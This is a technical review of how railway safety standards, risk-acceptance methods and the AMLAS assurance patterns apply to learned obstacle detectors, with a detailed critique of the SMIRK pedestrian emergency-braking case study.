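# Safety arguments for machine-learning components in certified railway systems

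## Railway certification, safety cases and why a learned component does not fit

A railway safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a train or signalling system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In Europe, a manufacturer must make this argument before a new system may enter service. The procedure assumes that someone can specify what each part should do and then check the part against that specification. A learned component does not fit this procedure well because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The usual example is an obstacle detector, a neural network that uses camera images of the track ahead to report whether something is in the way.

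The demand for such detectors comes from automation, which railways measure by grade of automation (GoA). At GoA 0 a driver runs the train on sight, and at GoA 1 an automatic protection system backs up the driver. At GoA 2 the train accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver in the cab watches the track. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but an attendant is on board. At GoA 4 there are no staff on board.

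*Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues) dates driverless metros to the 1980s, with the Port Island Line in Kobe and the VAL in Lille. Those systems need special equipment on the track as well as on the train. Autonomous main-line trains are meant to run on existing, unmodified track, so the train itself has to read lineside signals and detect obstacles such as fallen trees. Designers turn to machine learning for these tasks.

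### What an authority approves

Boucault and colleagues, who work for the French railway safety authority (EPSF), explain that under European law an authority authorises a vehicle or a fixed installation, never the piece of equipment that contains the learning algorithm. There is therefore no procedure for certifying the AI itself. The safety demonstration has to describe the whole vehicle, show where the learned component sits in it, and trace what the vehicle does with each output.

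In their example, a detector classifies a camera image as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train carries on if there is no obstacle and triggers the emergency brake for a human, animal, tree or rock. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed to limit the risk from fire. Mistaking a person for an animal therefore has no consequence, since the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train accelerate towards them. An accuracy figure averaged over the six classes would hide this difference, and identifying which errors are dangerous requires knowing how the train reacts to each class.

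### The three standards

Three European standards matter most here, all from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization.

EN 50126 covers a system's life cycle and risk management. According to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the maker identifies the hazards, assesses the risks, works out how far each risk must be reduced, turns those reductions into safety requirements for the whole system and selects an architecture that can meet them. The second part of EN 50126 gives methods for dividing these requirements among subsystems. According to NEK (2017), the Norwegian standards body, it also gives methods for assigning a safety integrity level, or SIL, to each safety-related electronic function, but not to non-electronic functions.

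EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling systems. Its new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), defined the safety case in draft as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. (The word "specified" will cause trouble below.) The 2018 edition laid the document out in six parts:

- a definition of the system;
- a report on quality management;
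- a report on safety management;
- a technical safety report, which explains why the design is safe, including when parts of it fail;
- the related safety cases on which this one depends;
- a conclusion.

The 2026 edition still has clauses on all the middle parts. It also distinguishes generic safety cases from specific ones. A supplier can therefore write one safety case for a product meant for many applications, and the safety case for a particular installation can build on it. The generic safety case is about as close as a component comes to an approval of its own. CENELEC requires national bodies to withdraw conflicting standards by 31 May 2029. According to EVS's *Railway applications* (2018), the Estonian catalogue entry for the older edition, a manufacturer that follows that edition is still presumed to conform to the EU directive on railway interoperability.

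Railway software has its own standard, EN 50716. In 2023 it replaced EN 50128, the signalling standard that older projects still cite, and EN 50657, the standard for rolling stock. The deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards passed on 30 October 2026. Under EN 50716, engineers decompose the system requirements into software requirements, derive an architecture from those, split the architecture into components and write the code. At each step a verifier checks the result against the step before, and testers trace every test back to a requirement. An independent assessor then judges the process, the people and the product.

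Henon (2025) summarizes the three standards in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a talk for the International Union of Railways. EN 50126 bases safety on how people build the system. EN 50129 requires every logged error, systematic or random, to be mitigated as exhaustively as possible. EN 50128 and its successor require each piece of software to match its detailed specification. Henon calls this a "white box" view of safety, in which an engineer can verify every decision. A trained network does not fit this view because it is a black box.

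### Integrity levels, hazard rates and two kinds of fault

A SIL is a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. Each grade corresponds to a band of tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation. The bands below come from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), and the last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

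| SIL | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and function | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) and the control of the speed profile are SIL 4, while door management is SIL 3. Below SIL 1 is a further grade, Basic Integrity, for functions where a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or worse is tolerable. Strictly, EN 50129 ties the SIL to a tolerable *functional* failure rate. A hazard can arise from several functions, so engineers first divide its tolerable hazard rate (THR) among them. When a single function causes the hazard, the two rates can be equal, and much of the literature uses THR for both.

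The rates make sense for hardware because engineers know from experience roughly how often parts such as relays and memory chips fail at random, and can calculate a rate for the assembly. Systematic faults, by contrast, are mistakes in the specification, design or code. They are present from the first day and cause the same failure every time the triggering conditions occur. CENELEC's software standard states that all software faults are systematic, and that there is no known way to prove safety-related software free of faults once it is fairly complex.

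For software, then, the SIL determines which methods to use. EN 50716 lists techniques in tables and marks some as mandatory and others as highly recommended at each SIL. The required techniques are the same for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4. When a supplier describes a program as SIL 4 software, this means that a competent team built it with the prescribed methods and an assessor agreed, not that anyone measured its failure rate over a hundred thousand years of operation.

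A trained network's errors have features of both kinds of fault. Once its parameters are frozen, the network normally gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic in the sense of the standard. They look random from outside because no two images from a moving train are quite alike. Later attempts at a safety argument differ on whether this apparent randomness justifies treating the count of misses on a test set like the failure rate of a relay.

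Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy and that this falls short of the hazard rates in the table. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison mixes units, because accuracy is a share of images and a hazard rate is a number of events per hour. Converting one to the other requires knowing how often a train meets an obstacle. As an invented example, suppose a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours and the detector misses one obstacle in a hundred. Missed obstacles then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, at the strict end of the SIL 1 band. Because the rate depends on the line as well as the detector, a mediocre detector on a well-fenced line could miss fewer obstacles per hour than a good one on a line with many level crossings.

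### Three ways to accept a risk

The standards leave open how safe is safe enough. EU law answers that with a common safety method for risk assessment, Implementing Regulation 402/2013. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, walk through it step by step. The company that proposes a change, called the proposer, first defines the system: its purpose, functions, boundaries and surroundings. A team with wide expertise then identifies the reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard log. Some risks are so small that the team can class them as broadly acceptable. For every other hazard the proposer has to choose at least one of three principles:

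1. Follow a code of practice, meaning recognised rules that already control the hazard.
2. Compare the system with a reference system, a similar one with a long record of safe use under similar conditions.
3. Estimate the risk explicitly and show that it meets a criterion.

Whichever principle the proposer chooses, it yields safety measures. The selected measures become safety requirements, and the proposer must demonstrate that the system fulfils them before the change is accepted.

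Walter and Hegemann, both at Deutsche Bahn, tried all three on a real project, a robot called ARGO that drives under a high-speed train and photographs it with five cameras. Software then checks the photographs for cracks, dents and torn cables, which maintenance staff now look for by eye. Since most photographs show nothing wrong, the software learns what an undamaged train looks like and gives a high anomaly score to anything that differs.

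Codes of practice covered ARGO's conventional software but did not fully cover its learned model. EN 50716 does not strictly apply to ARGO, which is neither a signalling system nor on-board equipment. Deutsche Bahn's safety department nonetheless treated the robot as comparable, as a kind of train sensor that takes a reading every so many kilometres, and used the standard as the basis for the conventional software. For the learned model, a research institute searched railway, automotive, medical and aviation rulebooks. It found many under development and several that dealt with single topics, but none that covered everything ARGO needed.

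The second principle failed as well. A Finnish train scanner and a Swiss measuring train with cameras do related work, but both assist human inspectors, and neither had a good enough record to justify replacing the inspectors.

That left explicit estimation, the most laborious of the three. The team sorted the AI-related hazards into clusters such as labelling, image quality, synthetic data and monitoring, and derived safety requirements for each. Part of the evidence is to come from a "shadow experiment", in which the robot and a human worker inspect the same trains over the same period, on the principle that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces. How to score the experiment is unsettled, for example whether the robot can make up for missing a cracked bolt by finding a torn cable that the worker overlooked. One option is to allow such offsetting only between functions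 of the same SIL, but Walter and Hegemann leave the question to future research. They add that there are hardly any good figures for human performance in railway maintenance.

Any learned component with a new task will probably follow the same path through the regulation. Codes of practice and reference systems both draw on accumulated experience, and none exists yet for such a component. Its safety therefore has to be shown mainly by an explicit argument, which needs a defined structure.

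### The same argument for a door and for a detector

Deutsche Bahn wrote its argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as many projects in this field do. GSN shows a safety argument as a tree. Rectangles contain claims, called goals, and parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Context and assumptions appear at the side, and each branch ends in a circle representing a piece of evidence.

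Here is a small tree for a conventional function, the release of a train's doors:

- **Goal 1:** The control unit releases a door only when the train stands still and there is a platform on that side.
  - *Context:* this type of train; SIL 3; the speed and platform sensors have safety cases of their own.
  - *Strategy:* argue separately over requirements, software and hardware.
  - **Goal 2:** The written requirements cover every situation that matters. *Evidence:* the hazard log, and a review by engineers who did not write the requirements.
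  - **Goal 3:** The software does what the requirements state. *Evidence:* tests traced to each requirement, analysis of the code, and measurements of how much of the code the tests exercised.
  - **Goal 4:** Random hardware faults cause a wrong release less than once in ten million hours. *Evidence:* a failure-rate calculation.

The simplest version of the function has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the driver has pressed the button, whether the train is at a standstill and whether there is a platform. A tester can quickly try all eight combinations. A real door control has more inputs and some awkward degraded modes, but the same logic applies. Boucault and colleagues reason that if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, the result will be the expected one. Goals 2, 3 and 4 are these three conditions, and together they establish Goal 1.

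If the safety argument covers the obstacle detector instead of the door control, Goal 1 becomes "the detector reports every obstacle in the train's path early enough for the train to stop". Goal 4 still applies, because the processor that runs the network can fail at random like any other, and engineers can calculate how often.

Goal 3 seems to be met too. The program that runs the network is ordinary code, mostly multiplication and addition, and a tester can show that it performs these correctly. But this evidence no longer supports the goal at the top of the tree. What the detector does with a picture depends on the values of its parameters, often millions of them, which are set by training. A network with badly chosen parameters runs on the same correct code as a good one. Boucault and colleagues point out that applying the rules correctly does not by itself guarantee the expected result,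 and that someone must also show that the learning went well.

Test coverage measurements lose their meaning for a related reason. In door-control software, an untested branch represents a situation that nobody has tried. A typical image network performs the same operations on every picture, so a code coverage report would show close to 100 per cent after one photograph of an empty track, even though no other scene had been tested.

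The most serious gap is at Goal 2. Nobody can define an obstacle in terms of pixels. If somebody could, a programmer would code the definition and training would be unnecessary. "Detect every person on the track" states a purpose but does not give testers a list of cases to work through. They cannot test every possible image either, because a one-megapixel greyscale image can take about 10 to the power of 2.4 million different values. Instead of a specification, the developers have a collection of labelled examples, which someone chose and which is bound to be incomplete.

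This is the specification gap. Better testing tools alone would not close it, because a test compares behaviour with a requirement, and the detector's requirement is partly missing. The safety case therefore needs new branches to argue that the training data represent the railway well enough, that the training succeeded, and that the test results carry over to track outside the training and test data. The standards that guided Goals 2 to 4 offer no accepted evidence for any of these claims.

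### What EN 50716 has to offer on machine learning

EN 50716 addresses machine learning in two places. One is its table of software architecture techniques, which marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as "NR" (not recommended) for SIL 1 to SIL 4. For Basic Integrity, the table has a dash, meaning no recommendation for or against.

A maker may still use a "not recommended" technique if it first sets out the rationale in the quality assurance plan or a document to which the plan refers. For each SIL, the same annex also lists approved combinations of techniques. If a maker uses one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and may check only that the team applied it correctly. None of the approved combinations for software architecture includes machine learning, so a maker who uses it loses that protection and has to persuade the assessor from first principles, which is a greater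 burden than documenting the rationale.

The other place is Annex C.3, which is guidance and not binding. It separates the parts of a machine-learning system that fit the standard from the part that does not. Building the model and writing the training algorithm count as conventional software engineering, and where a SIL applies, so do the standard's requirements. The platform software that runs the trained network is conventional too. The trained behaviour remains, and for this CENELEC names four challenges that it calls hard, in the sense that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or with those under development:

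- The training data must be complete and accurate enough that a situation missing from them is sufficiently unlikely to occur in practice.
- Engineers cannot see or analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know what their tests cover and cannot supplement the tests with static analysis (the inspection of code without running it).
- The value of machine learning lies in generalising to cases that nobody defined in advance, and for those very cases it is difficult to check whether the network has learned the correct function.
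- Small changes to a picture can completely change the answer, partly because the network captures statistical correlations and no causal relations.

The first and third of these are two aspects of the specification gap. The second is the loss of evidence under Goal 3. The fourth is a different kind of problem, since it concerns how the network behaves on inputs close to images it gets right.

CENELEC's April 2026 draft amendment to this text, also titled *Railway Applications*, introduces no new technical requirements. It clarifies that the "not recommended" line concerns functions that run on the railway and does not directly apply to support tools, such as an AI assistant that helps to write code or test cases. It keeps the four challenges almost word for word, including the admission that they are hard. It removes the 2023 text's observation that industry was using machine-learning components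 only where rigorous software verification was not required. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment.

Somewhat more guidance is available outside the railway sector. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, covers functional safety and AI systems in general. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, it divides AI development into three stages (acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data, and generating outputs), states that code coverage does not work for such systems, and recommends architectural safeguards, robust learning techniques and monitoring during operation. A more detailed specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. TR 5469 builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. EN 50129 is aligned with IEC 61508, so the report's ideas should carry over to railways fairly easily. But a technical report is guidance,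 and an assessor does not have to accept an argument because it follows one.

### Bounding the problem: the operational design domain

Even if nobody can specify a learned component's behaviour, engineers can specify the conditions in which the system is designed to work. These conditions, such as the kind of track, weather, light and speed, form its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from automated driving on roads, and since May 2025 a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, has defined it for rail. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give an example from a factory, where a network inspects welds in photographs. Its ODD sets limits for brightness and allows the image to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and the part to be up to 5 millimetres out of place.

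An authority authorises a train for an area of use, which today concerns technical compatibility with the network. Boucault and colleagues suggest that for a train with a learned component, the area of use might also have to include limits on speed, light and weather, and that the maker would have to guarantee that the train stays within them.

An ODD makes some claims testable. Developers can use it to decide what data to collect, and a monitor on the train can check current conditions against it. It does not supply the missing specification, because a single combination of conditions, such as "fog, dusk, curved track", covers an unlimited number of different images. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With *N* attributes, where attribute *i* can take *nᵢ* values, there are *n₁ × n₂ × … × n_N* combinations, so ten attributes with five values each give 9,765,625.

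To cope with the number of tests, Walter and Hegemann suggest running many of them in simulation and using pairwise testing, which selects a much smaller set of tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. They support pairwise testing with case studies in which many failures came from one characteristic or from two in combination, but those studies examined faults in conventional software. Whether neural networks fail in the same way is an open question, and a safety case that relies on pairwise testing would need to show that they do.

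### Where the EU AI Act comes in

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk and sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" ones, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. Industry papers tend to put railways straight into this class. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications are high-risk and therefore face stringent requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

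The Act's high-risk requirements apply to railways only indirectly. An AI safety component of a product counts as high-risk if EU product legislation listed in Annex I covers the product and requires a third party to assess it. The railway interoperability directive, 2016/797, is in Section B of that annex, alongside the laws on cars, ships' equipment and civil aviation. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, nearly all of the Act's other provisions do not apply to Section B products. The classification rule still applies, as do a provision on evaluation and review and a set of articles that amend the sectoral laws. The amendment to the railway directive obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further railway rules about AI safety components.

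A learned obstacle detector on a main-line train can therefore be high-risk in name while the duties that normally follow from the name do not bind its maker directly. They will arrive, if they do, through future railway legislation. Until then the standards and the common safety method decide the matter. (The Act's separate list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, mentions road traffic but not railways.)

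Equipment outside the vehicle can be harder to classify. At the end of 2024, Deutsche Bahn had not decided whether ARGO, a workshop robot, was high-risk or limited-risk. The company included the high-risk requirements in its hazard log anyway, which seems prudent for a system that inspects bogies.

### What is in service today

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who all work for the French train manufacturer Alstom, state at the start of their September 2026 paper that AI is currently applied only to non-safety-critical railway functions. They attribute this to strict standards and regulations. They add that AI is not used in cases such as an obstacle on the rails, where lives are at stake, because these require trust and high integrity levels. This account deserves some weight because Alstom has a commercial reason to claim the opposite.

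The paper cites one apparent exception, an expert system that Klein described in 1991. It acted as a "safety bag", a checker of safety conditions, in the Elektra electronic interlocking, and interlockings are among the most safety-critical railway equipment. This was AI in an older sense of the word, with rules that engineers wrote and an assessor could read, so it had no specification gap. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that, for now, the only safe way to obtain a trustworthy explanation is to use a model whose workings people can read, such as a decision tree or a linear regression. That may be workable for track circuits or point machines. It is much less promising for camera images, where deep networks are used because simple models perform so poorly.

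The harder cases are in maintenance. The Swiss measuring train already uses AI to look for defects in rails, and a broken rail can derail a train. Such systems count as assistance because a person makes the decision. Boucault and colleagues treat assistance as a separate category, but they note that if the algorithm fails to report a crack, the human operator has nothing to check and no reason to react.

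## The AMLAS argument patterns and their application to a pedestrian detector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Its argument patterns are templates of claims and sub-claims that engineers fill in for a particular system. Each of the six stages has one pattern, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised the final stage and worked through an example, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

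AMLAS is not specific to any industry. It is designed mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, which is how developers usually train obstacle detectors. It starts from safety requirements that system engineers have already derived from the hazards of the whole system. The resulting argument covers only the component, so a train manufacturer would still have to incorporate it into the vehicle's safety case.

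### The six patterns

| Stage | Top claim | Sub-claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | The requirements hold through development (stages 2 to 5) and through deployment (stage 6) | None directly; descriptions of the system, environment and component set the context |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model, as developed, satisfies the allocated requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of the allocated ones; the model meets them, for performance and for robustness | Expert review or simulation for the translation; stage 5 for the rest |
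| 3. Data | The data for development and verification are sufficient | The data requirements are sufficient; the data meet them for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | A report justifying the requirements; validation results for each of the four properties |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model passes the developers' own tests; the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate | Internal test results; a log of development decisions |
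| 5. Verification | The model meets each safety requirement | Verification is independent of development; tests on unseen data, formal proofs or both show that the requirement holds | Test and proof results; a log justifying the verification data and methods |
| 6. Deployment | The allocated requirements still hold once the component is in the system | Differences in hardware or software do no harm; integration tests succeed; a process deals with broken assumptions during operation | A deployment validation report; the integration test plan and results |

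The first pattern contains an explicit assumption that the system's engineers identified the right safety requirements. If they overlooked a hazard, the five later stages could all succeed and the component could still be dangerous. AMLAS leaves the justification for this assumption to the safety case for the whole system.

The stop-sign example shows how the stages connect. Paterson and colleagues start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which engineers might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on an average 1,000 miles of road gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. A camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so the detector can fail on some frames without the car missing the sign.

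They derive three requirements from these considerations. Within 80 metres, the detector must find a stop sign in its correct place in 95 per cent of frames. It may report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and it must locate signs to within 1.2 metres. They do not give the calculation behind the 95 per cent, and the figure is hard to interpret. A detector satisfies it if it misses every sign in one frame out of twenty, which is harmless, but also if it misses one sign in twenty in every frame, which is not. Consecutive frames look much alike, so errors in them tend to occur together.

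In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues turn the three requirements into a single one for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports), precision (the share of its reports that are correct) and the accuracy of the reported position. Better precision can therefore make up for worse recall, although missing a stop sign and reporting one that isn't there have different consequences. Hawkins and colleagues had warned against relying on a single measure for this reason. Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers must show that a model with a score of 0.90 also meets the three original requirements, but their example does not show this.

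The model must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. These conditions form 1,728 combinations, and stage 3 requires pictures of every combination that can occur.

### What takes the place of the specification

Hawkins and colleagues call essentially the same specification gap the "semantic gap". AMLAS replaces the missing specification with three kinds of requirement. Performance requirements specify how often the model must be right, robustness requirements specify the conditions under which it must stay right, and data requirements govern the examples from which it learns.

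Data requirements can be specific. For stop signs, every labelled box must enclose the entire sign, including any part hidden behind a branch. If the car is for British roads and the photographs come from Germany, the data must exclude pictures of signs that Britain does not use. When an analysis finds too little heavy rain in the data, the developers add synthetic pictures of it. All of this can be checked, which makes it an improvement on "detect every stop sign".

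It is harder to show that the requirements are sufficient. For the train door, Goal 2 was that the written requirements cover every situation that matters. The corresponding AMLAS claim is weaker, because meeting the data requirements need only make it *possible* to develop a model that satisfies the safety requirements. The evidence is a justification report, typically based on expert review and statistical analysis. AMLAS therefore leaves the specification gap open, but it requires an explicit claim about the gap that an assessor can find and dispute. Whether that claim holds is largely a matter of judgement.

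Stages 4 and 5 use three separate data sets. Developers train and tune the model on the first and test candidate models on the second. An independent team keeps the third, the verification data, hidden from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who saw a picture the model failed on could train it to handle that picture without fixing the wider weakness. The verification team should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, so the verification data may contain far more fog and darkness than an ordinary journey would.

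Engineers can also attempt a formal proof, usually that no change smaller than a certain size to a picture will alter the network's answer. Such proofs do not yet scale to many industrial networks, and they can be hard to relate to real conditions. Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing a network tolerates a change of 0.06 in the pixel values of one picture reveals little about how it behaves in rain.

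The 2021 pattern for stage 6 focused on erroneous inputs and outputs. It required monitors to detect them and the rest of the system to respond acceptably. The 2025 pattern gives more weight to the assumptions behind the earlier evidence. For instance, engineers may need to compress the network to run it on a vehicle's computer, which can reduce its accuracy. They must then repeat the verification tests on the actual hardware.

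### SMIRK, a complete example from the car industry

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues developed SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system for cars, at the Swedish research institute RISE and Lund University with several engineering companies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. They published the code, the data and the whole safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

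The system's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car would hit one in less than four seconds, YOLOv5, a standard object-detection network with about 7.5 million parameters, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is on the ground. If both checks pass, the car brakes with full force.

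Borg and colleagues deliberately chose ideal operating conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open green fields on either side. It is a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

SMIRK's hazard analysis found two ways for the learned component to cause harm. It could miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, for example if another car is close behind, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. SMIRK's guard against unfamiliar inputs is there to prevent ghost braking.

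The team then filled in the patterns with the 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. One company, Semcon, led the network's training, and engineers from another, Infotiv, led the independent verification. The team relied on testing alone in stage 5 because it considered formal methods too immature for a network this complex.

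### The data

All the images come from the simulator. Borg and colleagues took eight human figures from its catalogue and ran each through 616 scenarios, varying the walking speed, the direction and the distance from the car, for a total of 4,928 scenarios with people. Another 100 scenarios contained a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road, to test whether the system would brake for an object that isn't a person.

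They divided the data by figure, so that no test figure appeared in the training data. The training data contained two men, one woman and the cylinder. The internal tests used another man, another woman, the sphere and the cone. The 208,884 verification images showed a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. This is a much stricter test than dividing the images at random, which would have put nearly identical pictures of the same figure in both the training and test data.

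The simulator is a serious limitation for ghost braking. A simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, and the network saw no dogs, bins or road signs. Apart from empty scenery, the only thing it learned to distinguish from a person was the cylinder, which appeared in 0.23 per cent of the development images. Borg and colleagues call it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

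### Requirements and results

SMIRK has six numerical performance requirements. The table shows the results for four of them on the verification data, first for the pedestrian network alone and then with the guard switched on.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
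| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met the other two requirements. It had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It had to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second.

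The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections, both here and in the internal tests, where the rate was 0.42 per cent. With the guard, it stayed well within the limit. The guard rejected all the geometric shapes, and most of the remaining false detections were of real but distant children whose position the network had outlined too inaccurately to count as correct.

A second shortfall is easier to overlook. Under the written requirement, the detector may miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but the test report applies a limit of 3 per cent. With the guard on, the result was 2.3 per cent, which passes the test but fails the requirement as written. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Either the requirement or the test limit is presumably a mistake, but this requirement matters more than most because it is the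 one that covers misses in quick succession.

The origin of the limits is also a weak point. The figure of 93 per cent comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues showed in a feasibility study and in system tests that SMIRK can reach it. However, the safety case does not derive the figure from an acceptable number of accidents, so it does not show that 93 per cent is safe enough.

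### Who the detector misses

AMLAS does not prescribe which groups to examine separately, so Borg and colleagues chose theirs, partly for technical reasons and partly for fairness. The recall figures below are calculated from their counts for the verification data and include distances beyond 80 metres unless the row gives a range.

| Group | Recall, network alone | Recall with guard |
|---|---|---|
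| Businesswoman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Male construction worker | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Partly outside the picture | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Closer than 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50 to 80 m | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The low figure for the child is mostly due to distance. Within 80 metres, SMIRK detected the child in 99.4 per cent of images. Most of the misses were farther away, where a child covers only a few pixels and the requirements no longer apply.

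Pedestrians at the edge of the picture are a more serious problem. With the guard on, SMIRK missed them in more than a fifth of images. Borg and colleagues record this as a known and expected weakness, because partly hidden people are difficult for any detector. But they also say the component must perform as required in every situation within the operating conditions. A person stepping into view from the side is surely such a situation, so on a strict reading SMIRK does not meet this requirement.

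### The side effects of the guard

The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It learned from the training images, so it reconstructs similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake. The guard ignores objects closer than 10 metres because it proved unreliable at that range. Once the guard rejects an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later images show.

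Within 80 metres, the guard cut false detections, which can cause ghost braking, from 330 to 23, but it increased missed pedestrians about fourteenfold, from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car.

The extra misses were also spread very unevenly among the pedestrians. Of the 2,762 across all distances, 2,546 involved the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the businesswoman. This is probably because the guard is designed to reject unfamiliar inputs, and the worker looked least like the three people in the training data. The log of erroneous behaviour that AMLAS requires includes distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the guard's weakness at close range, but not the worker. This result would be especially worrying for a railway, because many of the people legitimately on the track are workers in protective clothing.

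The final tests put the whole system through 38 scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. The team selected these from 2,754 possible combinations by pairwise testing, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In two scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. These tests show that the parts work together, but 25 pedestrian scenarios are far too few to detect a failure that occurs once in a hundred encounters.

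### What changes on rails

The first difference is stopping distance. A car at 70 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 24 metres, well within SMIRK's 80 metres. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s², an illustrative figure for emergency braking, needs nearly a kilometre. SMIRK's four-second warning would come when the train was 178 metres away. The camera would also be inadequate, because it spreads 752 pixels over 45 degrees. An adult is about 20 pixels tall at 80 metres and less than two at one kilometre. A train therefore needs a longer lens or other sensors, which require new data and new tests.

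A railway system also has to locate each obstacle relative to the train's track. SMIRK relies on radar to predict collisions, on the assumption that the car and the object both keep moving in a straight line. A train follows the rails around a curve, so someone who seems to be off to one side may be in its path. A person on the neighbouring line may be in no danger from the train. The system therefore needs data on where the rails run and how the points are set. If another learned component detects the rails in the image, that component needs a safety argument too.

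Examples are also scarce. Trains rarely meet people or fallen trees on the open line, and no railway can put people in front of moving trains to photograph them. Recordings will therefore not cover all the combinations of weather, light and distance that stage 3 requires. Hawkins and colleagues allow simulated data if the developers identify how the simulation differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter. SMIRK did not have to meet this condition, because it was meant to run only in the simulator that produced its data.

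Finally, SMIRK depends on a human driver. When the guard rejects an image as unfamiliar, the system leaves the braking to the driver, and the safety case counts this as an acceptable response. At GoA 4 there is nobody to take over, so the system would have to slow or stop the train whenever the guard rejected an image, and each false alarm would cause a delay or an unnecessary emergency stop.

### Is the method too general?

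In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) object that AMLAS is generic because it presumes no particular AI capabilities or shortcomings. They add that even for SMIRK, which has very restricted operating conditions, the argument is huge, and it is unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough. Both work at Siemens, which took part in a project to argue the safety of a driverless regional train. Their own method starts from a list of known AI safety concerns.

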